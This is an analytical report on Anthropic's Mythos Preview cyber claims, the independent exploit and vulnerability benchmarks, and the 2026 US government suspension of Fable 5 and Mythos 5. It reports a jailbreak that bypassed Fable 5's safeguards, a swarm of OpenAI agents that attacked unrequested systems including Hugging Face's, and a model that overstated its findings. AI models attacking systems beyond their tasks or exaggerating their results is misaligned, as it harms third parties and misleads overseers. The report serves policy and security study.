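|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE | The faulty function, with context and hints | 8 of 8 models found it | 1 of 8 models fully recovered it |
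| Semgrep, harder version | The whole file | No model fully found it, though GPT-5.4 got partway in 2 of 8 tries | No model fully found it |
| Semgrep, easier version | The faulty function | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all identified the problem | No model found it reliably, though Opus 4.6 fully explained it once |

Semgrep's result is a good reason not to conclude from AISLE's test that a cheap model could have made the same discoveries unaided. It is weaker evidence that Opus 4.6 could not have made them. Anthropic spread its thousand OpenBSD runs over many files and did not say how often Mythos Preview looked at the right file and missed the flaw. A model with a 5% chance of finding a flaw on each try has about a two-in-three chance of missing it eight times in a row, but would almost certainly find it within a hundred tries.

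Results also depend heavily on how testers present the code. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes a workflow that divided programs into chunks for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 to review. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs with this method, while GPT-5.4 never did. In earlier tests by Semgrep, Opus 4.6 had to read the whole file and missed the same flaw all eight times.

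AISLE then removed most of the help by using a simple scanner, described in Fort's *System Over Model*, that asks a cheap model to examine each file in a program separately. Each of six models found the FreeBSD flaw at least once in three tries when given the file that contained it. Fort also scanned the core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files, and got hundreds of possible bugs. He reviewed the 30 or 40 most promising, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one new bug. Model use for all of this cost less than $100. Fort did not claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw this way.

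AISLE sells a system that can use any company's models to find and fix software flaws, so it gains if customers think the choice of model matters little. Semgrep reported that filtering code with conventional tools first worked better than simply asking a model, and it sells such tools, so it also has an interest. Both companies published enough detail for readers to see what their tests left out. Together with Vidoc's result, their evidence suggests that a well-organised team could already find some of the showcased flaws with models on sale to the public.

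### One flaw in cURL, 271 in Firefox

The best-known sceptical result comes from cURL, a data-transfer tool built into a vast number of devices. heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* explains that a third party ran Mythos Preview on cURL's code. The model found one low-severity vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg, the project's lead developer, concluded in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that "the big hype around this model so far was primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools had, although he acknowledged that there were easier flaws to find when those tools were used.

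cURL still had many undiscovered vulnerabilities in May. Defenders of Anthropic usually argue that little was left to find because cURL is unusually well audited, and that seemed plausible at the time. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a single later release fixed 18 more vulnerabilities, including four of medium severity and one that had been in the code since 2001. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg announced another batch for October, including one he called "rather significant". By November he had counted 81 for the year. Mythos Preview must have missed the flaw from 2001, and presumably many of the others.

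A single search by anyone else might also have missed the 18 flaws, which came from many researchers. AISLE says it found six of them, more than any other security organisation. In June, a security engineer from Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, finished a week-long review of cURL that produced 22 issues. When Stenberg sent his weekly email on 12 June 2026, the project had confirmed only one of those issues as a vulnerability.

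Anthropic's later service did not do much better than Mythos Preview had at finding vulnerabilities in curl. According to Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the service reported 45 vulnerabilities in November, of which the project confirmed five, all low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs. He thought the reports were high quality but that the service labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. Anthropic does not seem to say which model the service uses, so this is only indirect evidence about Mythos Preview.

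Mozilla, by contrast, credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 of the 423 security flaws it fixed in Firefox in April 2026. A browser is much larger than cURL and offers attackers many more ways in, so the effect of a stronger model may be easier to see there. But the figure does not show how many flaws an older model would have found with the same effort.

The research organisation Epoch AI found the same difficulty across the industry. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which collects the public evidence up to June, counted serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. However, Anthropic's partners had just received free credits to search for flaws, and more searching finds more flaws whichever model is used.

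*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, argues that language models do best on material that resembles their training data, such as major browsers and widely used open-source code. It also warns that the showcased examples might not be typical. Mythos Preview's record on Firefox may therefore be a poor guide to how it would do on the unusual software that runs a factory.

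XBOW, which sells automated security testing, came closest to a controlled comparison of how well models find vulnerabilities. It took old versions of open-source web applications with known vulnerabilities and gave each model up to 80 actions to find a flaw and prove it could be exploited. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Mythos for Offensive Security* that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both could read the source code. If Opus 4.6 missed 20 flaws out of 100, a 42% reduction would mean that Mythos Preview missed about 12.

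Ziegler called that a major advance, but it is far smaller than the difference between 2 Firefox exploits and 181. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was even smaller, and it was not the best choice on XBOW's tests once he accounted for running costs. He also found that it tended to overstate the practical importance of its discoveries. Other security companies reported that such models worked best alongside experienced researchers, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). XBOW tested the model at Anthropic's invitation, but it also has a reason to stress the limits of a model used alone, because it sells a system built around such models.

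Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too. It thought the practical gains were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Those gains matter because people have to check what a model reports, but most readers would not call them a leap in the ability to find flaws.

### Building exploits

The independent evidence strongly supports Anthropic's claims about exploits. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. It gave each model the patch for the flaw, so the model did not have to find the flaw itself, and left Chrome's normal protections on. Software checked how far each model got, from reaching the faulty code to running code of its own choosing. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws some of the models took to each stage, counting the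 best of three runs.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside V8's sandbox | Got beyond the sandbox | Ran code of its choice | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's own coding tool | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |

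The models differ only moderately in how often they can trigger a flaw, but almost all of them fail to get past the sandbox, a barrier meant to contain the damage. Mythos Preview got past it about half the time. When Lee and Brumley added coaching during the runs, Mythos Preview reached the last stage on 16 flaws, and GPT-5.5 still reached it on none. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reported slightly higher scores for both on the benchmark's public leaderboard, with 21 flaws for Mythos Preview and two for GPT-5.5.

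Mythos Preview cost four times as much per run as GPT-5.5, but cost does not seem to explain the gap in their results. GPT-5.5 never reached the last stage in 123 ordinary runs, and Lee and Brumley saw no sign that the weaker models were running out of time. A more serious concern is that the flaws were public, so Mythos Preview's training data may have included them. The same concern later arose with GPT-6 Astra. The researchers also had access to Mythos Preview under an agreement with Anthropic, and published full transcripts only for the public models.

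Even some firms that questioned the discovery claim accepted the one about exploits. Semgrep's *Mythos* calls exploit building the model's biggest advance. Fort also suggested that exploit building was what set a model like Mythos Preview apart, although he expected the gap to narrow if other models had better tools.

### Why GPT-5.5 often looked just as good

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sold to anyone, matched Mythos Preview on several well-known tests. Most of these tests measured general hacking skill, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran some of the most important. Sceptics asked why Anthropic was withholding a model that seemed no more dangerous than GPT-5.5.

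AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level security puzzles. It was also the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Over ten attempts it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

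AISI later found that GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts, which matched Mythos Preview's first result. But by then AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports six successes in ten for that version. The newer version also completed a second simulated network in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic had given its partners this newer version in April. People who had called the two models equal were often comparing GPT-5.5 with a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one in use.

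Some of the tests had also become too easy to show how much the models differed. Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest puzzles on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Models with similar scores on easy tests may still differ greatly on harder ones. When Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, including newer and harder ones, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

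The evidence that Mythos Preview leads in general hacking is weaker than the evidence on exploits. With ten attempts each, two equally good models could easily score six and three by luck. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview is 3 to 13 months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 is 1 to 5 months ahead, so the margins of error overlap. Most of the tests combined in those estimates also measure exploit building.

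Not every later comparison favoured Mythos Preview. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* ranks it 15th of 17 by the share of one common kind of web flaw it found, behind a model that anyone can download. Semgrep cautioned that it had graded Mythos by a different method, and that the product it tested was set up to look for many kinds of flaw at once.

### What a short lead means for withholding

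Withholding a dangerous model helps only until somebody else releases an equally capable one. Open-weight models are the hardest to control once released because anyone can download and run them, and the developer can neither monitor users nor take the model back. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, roughly matched Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on simulated networks.

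If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an equally capable open model would arrive between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because its result does not show whether open models can repeat the unusually large jumps of April. OpenAI's Astra, a closed model, had a perfect score on ExploitBench by the beginning of September, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement.

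Even if attackers would soon have something similar, Anthropic had a good reason to restrict the model at first. AISI describes the gap as "preparation time", and Anthropic's partners had a great deal to prepare. When Anthropic announced the model, software makers had yet to fix more than 99% of the flaws it had found. Anthropic's disclosure rules allowed up to 135 days (about four and a half months) before it published the details of a flaw, and users then had to install the repairs. A lead of four to seven months is barely long enough for that, but it gives Anthropic very little reason to keep restricting the model for years.

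OpenAI had gained about as much time by withholding GPT-2 in 2019, but no patch could protect people from fake news. The value of delaying Mythos Preview depended on how many flaws the partners fixed.

Fort objects that withholding a tool that finds flaws makes software less safe, because its maintainers cannot use the tool. His own results weaken that objection. If cheap models can already find many flaws, maintainers outside Project Glasswing lost less by being excluded, and Anthropic mainly withheld the ability to build exploits, which attackers need more than defenders do. Fort wrote that defenders need full exploits much less often than they need reliable discovery and repair. Excluded defenders still lost something useful, because a working exploit proves that a reported flaw is real and saves them from investigating false alarms.

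### How a true claim can advertise

Anthropic was right that Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at building exploits. It was also right that the model could find serious unknown flaws, but nobody has shown that it was much better at finding them than Opus 4.6 would have been on the same budget. Anthropic announced the two abilities together, and the less certain one was easier for non-specialists to grasp because Anthropic could describe it as finding "thousands" of flaws.

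Outside confirmation made the announcement better advertising, because customers may take skill at attacking a browser as a sign of skill at everything else. Nothing in ExploitBench supports that assumption. The security firms that tested the model also publicized it while promoting themselves, and XBOW's evaluation ends by inviting readers to request a demonstration of XBOW's own product.

Stenberg's verdict of "primarily marketing" is therefore compatible with most of the evidence in Anthropic's favour. The scan of cURL tested the model's ability to find vulnerabilities, where the advance was hardest to see, and could not show whether it was unusually good at exploiting them. Anthropic could have made its claim more precise if it had given Opus 4.6 the same budget to search the same programs and published both totals, much as it had done for the Firefox exploits.

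## How the US government acted on the warnings

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on sale, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using it or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. In the meantime, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies at the government's request.

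Until then, developers had mostly decided for themselves how much a warning would hurt their business. Now officials who believed a model was dangerous might take it off the market, and companies preparing to sell shares had a new reason to think about how they described their products.

### An order that ruled out licensing

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June. Under the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Officials had 60 days to develop the tests and design a voluntary framework. Developers who joined would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would choose those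 partners with the government. Under section 3(c), this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence.

Trump postponed an earlier draft of the order in May, reportedly after several technology executives objected, and later signed a narrower version, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The order gave the government a way to judge a model without relying on the developer's designation. But neither the tests nor the framework was due until August, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week after the signing.

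### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times, and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak that got past some of the safeguards on Fable 5, which used the same underlying model as Mythos 5.

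*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking ability of every leading laboratory's models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

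Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and would not explain the threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

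Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had seen the technique used to find a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing, some of it by the US government. Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a process set out in law.

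Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. Anthropic later tested whether eight other models could produce the one exploit demonstration in the report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published by Anthropic, says that all eight could, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic obviously wanted that result, but Amazon and the government also had the report and could repeat the test.

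### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence to export something, effective immediately. The government had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model. Under export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, so the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, potentially including people it needed to fix the jailbreak.

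Lawyers doubted that using a model counts as an export, because a user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never receives the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of technology. It also notes that the department justified a ban on nationals of every foreign country with a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's authority plausible but noted that in January the House of Representatives had thought it necessary to pass a bill extending export controls to remote access. On 23 June a company called Legion Legaltech sued.

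No rule required the government to act when a developer called a model dangerous. Officials chose to intervene and then looked for a legal power that might allow it.

### How the models came back

On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had decided that appropriate safeguards were in place. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

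By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a common industry standard. The department cited commitments like these when it lifted the controls, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

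Anthropic wrote that researchers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the commitments probably did more than the new classifier to end the ban.

### What the suspension cost

Anthropic probably lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, but any estimate is rough. Its annualised revenue in early April was $30 billion, or about $82 million a day, so it would have sold about $1.5 billion over the 18 days. It kept most of that, because customers could still use its other models. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8, the obvious substitute, according to Puresource News. If a quarter of customers' spending would have gone to Fable 5, and they did the same work on Opus 4.8 at half the price, Anthropic would have lost about $185 million. If the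 share was half, it would have lost about $370 million.

Revenue had probably grown since April, which would raise these figures. But subscribers were due to get Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June, so their absence cost Anthropic little in the first ten days.

The share offering mattered far more than the lost sales. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so a 1% fall would have erased $9.65 billion, about fifty times the lower estimate of lost sales. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, suggested that investors might doubt whether the company could stay at the frontier if the government kept singling it out. The figure of roughly $1 trillion that Bove gave on 1 July shows no lasting fall, though private valuations are slow to reflect bad news.

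The ban also affected customers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that called either model and check which foreign employees could access it. About 100 security researchers signed an open letter arguing that the ban deprived defenders of the best models without removing any real risk.

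### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reported that the company knew it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer.

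The preview began on 26 June. OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, had not crossed the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI rated all three models High, one level below Critical.

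OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it, writing that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. OpenAI had agreed because it thought this was the surest way to a wider release within weeks.

That release came on 9 July, after CAISI had tested the model. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported that the administration had approved the release. A White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted," and said that companies alone decided when to release a model.

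The official described the executive order correctly. But that month Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Anthropic had just lost its best product for 18 days, so other companies would have found it hard to refuse a government request.

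| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Ordered a ban on foreign users, with civil and criminal penalties | Asked for a limited release |
| When | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Developer's public position | Mythos 5 too dangerous for the public, Fable 5 safe behind its safeguards | High in cybersecurity, below Critical |
| Who had access during the restriction | Nobody at first, then more than 100 US organisations for Mythos 5 | About 20 companies at first |
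| End of restriction on the public model | 1 July | 9 July |

### What officials were responding to

Amazon's jailbreak best explains the timing of the ban, because officials had let the launch go ahead and then acted within about a day of hearing from Jassy. But Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale, could do everything the jailbreak revealed. If that is right, the jailbreak cannot be the whole explanation. It presumably alarmed officials because they thought a much more dangerous model was behind Fable 5's safeguards. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

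Anthropic had helped to create that belief by telling the public since April that models of this class were too dangerous for general release. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote that if you keep describing your product as a munition, eventually "a government takes you at your word". In another remark, quoted by Kahn, he said that Anthropic "wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand".

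Officials had other sources of information, though, because they had worked with Anthropic on Mythos Preview and helped to test Fable 5's safeguards. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He had reason to say so, because a ban prompted by one executive's call would look arbitrary. He also said that his bureau did not do the assessment, and pointed to CAISI, whose researchers apparently thought highly of the safeguards. He may have meant that the government tested how powerful the model was, then decided that any gap in its safeguards was too risky.

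Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and so before Amazon had found anything. The government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, had ties to China. Anthropic cut off a firm at the government's request, but the episode damaged trust. There was also a report that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was unclear what evidence the government had, and that Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

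Hostility towards Anthropic may have contributed to the ban. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its refusal to allow some military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the ban. On 22 June OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which slightly outscored Mythos 5 on CyberGym, and Axios noted that it met far less political resistance. But CyberGym does not measure the ability to build exploits, at which Mythos Preview had stood out. Within days officials also restricted GPT-5.6, though they were on much better terms with OpenAI. Hostility might explain why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI a request, but not why both companies faced restrictions.

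The GPT-5.6 case also makes it unlikely that officials simply followed developers' labels. OpenAI had concluded that the model was below Critical, but officials limited it anyway because of what they thought it could do. Anthropic's warnings probably made officials more nervous about Mythos, and the jailbreak gave them an occasion to act. If Anthropic had said less, it might have avoided trouble for longer, but it could hardly have kept the model's ability secret while dozens of partners were using it to find flaws.

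### A costly signal or regulatory capture

A warning that can get a product banned is risky to issue, so outsiders might reasonably take it more seriously, depending on what they want to learn from it. The threat of a ban adds little credibility to a claim that a model is strong because, as with withholding a model, the developer with the strong model has the most to lose. If a developer exaggerated the danger of a mediocre model, officials would test it and leave it alone.

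The threat of a ban makes a warning better evidence of sincerity, because a company that had a strong model and cared only about money would now have a reason to keep quiet about the danger. That reason will weaken if the government tests every leading model itself, as the executive order intends, because silence will no longer protect companies. The threat is also of little use in judging Anthropic's warning in April, when the company had little reason to expect a ban. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the ban could discourage laboratories from being open with the government.

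In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means companies get control of the rules meant to restrain them. On this theory, Anthropic frightens governments into adopting rules that it can afford to follow but smaller competitors cannot.

Some events after the ban fit the theory. Anthropic began drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging jailbreaks, and proposed that binding rules apply to all frontier developers. It could spare engineers for the government's priorities and keep a team on call day and night. OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington while officials tested GPT-5.6, and spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time searching for jailbreaks. At an assumed $2 an hour, the computing would have cost about $1.4 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. A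 start-up with one product and little cash might find it much harder to wait weeks for officials to approve its customers.

The theory is weaker as an account of Anthropic's intentions. The company lost more from the government's intervention than any rival did, because its best product was kept off the market while competitors kept selling theirs. Technology executives had reportedly pushed back against the stronger draft of the executive order, which they would have had less reason to do if they expected strict rules to protect them. American export controls also don't bind the makers of Chinese models like Kimi K2.7, so they offer little protection from some of the cheapest competition.

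Days before the ban, Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should have the power to block a model if outside assessors found the risk unacceptable. He also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", protection that Rozenshtein thought the ban conspicuously lacked. A company can sincerely want such a law and still benefit from it. Whether the rules favour large firms will depend on details such as how long reviews take and whether small developers are exempt. Lawmakers can settle those details without knowing anyone's motives.

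The informal system that emerged in June may be the easiest kind to capture. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who called the system "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Because it has no published criteria and no appeal, a company's access to the market may depend on how well its executives get on with officials.

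### How developers worded later warnings

At launch, Anthropic said Fable 5's capabilities exceeded those of any model it had ever made generally available. Three weeks later, it wrote that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities", because the safeguards kept users from accessing them. The two statements are compatible, but the second is more cautious. Anthropic did not tone down its claims about Mythos 5, which it described in the same post as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

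OpenAI was unusually precise about what GPT-5.6 could not do when it announced the model. It named the threshold, stated that Sol had not crossed it, and described the attack that Sol had failed to complete. It also wrote that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. OpenAI had good reason to reassure officials, who were still deciding when it could release the model. Yet in the same post it advertised Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third as many output tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier models' safeguards, and that this would inconvenience some harmless users.

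In August OpenAI used the same distinction between High and Critical to explain two decisions that seemed to conflict. On Friday 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. The following Monday it released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained to refuse fewer requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reports that the new model completed 95% of advanced offensive requests, compared with 1.5% for Sol with its normal safeguards. OpenAI rated it High and offered it only to vetted users. A model rated below Critical can still be dangerous. GPT-5.6-Cyber had found two unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could combine to escape the engine's sandbox.

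When OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September, Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, told reporters without qualification that the model had the abilities that define that level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported the company's warning that Astra's safeguards might block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

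OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, but fear of a ban evidently did not stop it from giving Astra a more serious rating than it had given any other model. It may have thought the test results required that rating, or that officials would find out about them anyway. By September it had also been through one government review and knew that a restricted model could reach the public within two weeks.

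## Warnings before Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In roughly the ten weeks before the sale, a researcher resigned over fears that AI could kill everyone, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down, and the company said in its prospectus that it had met one of its own danger thresholds. With so much money at stake, Anthropic had an obvious reason to impress investors.

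Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of the prospectus on June 1. Days later, it suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development, if other countries agreed and someone could enforce the slowdown. Critics noticed the combination that month. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported the two events together and mentioned the old charge of "doom marketing".

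American rules restrict how a company can promote its shares before an offering. Anthropic announced the June filing in a few sentences, under a rule that allows little more than the basic facts. An essay about the dangers of AI need not mention shares, so regulators would find it harder to treat as a sales pitch. A sceptic could see such essays as a way to promote the shares despite the rules.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
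|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic files a confidential draft prospectus |
| Early September | Jacob Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls for slower progress in AI |
| 5 November | An outside evaluator reports that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before |
| 10 November | Anthropic announces that it has met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and starts marketing the shares |
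| 19 November | The shares begin trading |
| 30 November | Amodei announces a training delay and other commitments |

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon left Anthropic after four months as a researcher. His resignation post on X, in which he denied that the warnings were a "marketing stunt", soon had more than 115 million views. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that employees had to stay six months to keep any of their shares, so Coxon left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which might gain value if warnings make investors think more highly of AI companies in general.

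Coxon gave up Anthropic shares, which is good evidence that he meant what he wrote. He was also in a position to know what his colleagues believed, and he had no obvious reason to flatter them, since he was leaving in protest. Fortune (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, though they had more to gain from a high share price than he did. Staff could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026).

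But Coxon probably knew more about what researchers feared than about how executives decided what to publish. Serazio argued in reply to him that a company can employ sincere people and still profit from their fears. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would eventually make companies cut corners.

A few days later, Amodei published his own warning, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

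The second reason concerned an accident at OpenAI, a competitor. Amodei wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every developer should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it. The accident might help Anthropic look like the safer company, but he did not openly use it that way. He also acknowledged that Anthropic's warnings got it "accused of hype".

### The threshold for AI-accelerated progress

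On 10 November Anthropic began its roadshow, a series of presentations meant to persuade investors to buy its shares. It offered 825 million shares at an expected price of $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). In its amended prospectus, filed on Form S-1, the company also announced that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

That threshold applies if AI has already sped up progress enough, or if the company expects it to. Anthropic relied on the second condition, writing that it had based the judgement on future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Claude Opus 4's designation, by contrast, had concerned an existing model. The nearest precedent for such a forecast is OpenAI's High rating for GPT-5, which was partly a preparation for stronger versions.

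Anthropic announced this on the day it began asking the public for money, and AI that speeds up AI research is the kind of danger most likely to attract investors. Judged by timing alone, the announcement is one of the best cases for seeing such warnings as advertising.

However, Anthropic had not been eager to make the announcement. Earlier in the year it had decided, despite doubts, that neither Opus 4.6 nor Mythos Preview had crossed such a threshold. An outside evaluator then criticised it for understating the acceleration.

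The evaluator was METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Anthropic let METR's researchers review internal data and interview staff. In an assessment published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the report understated the acceleration.

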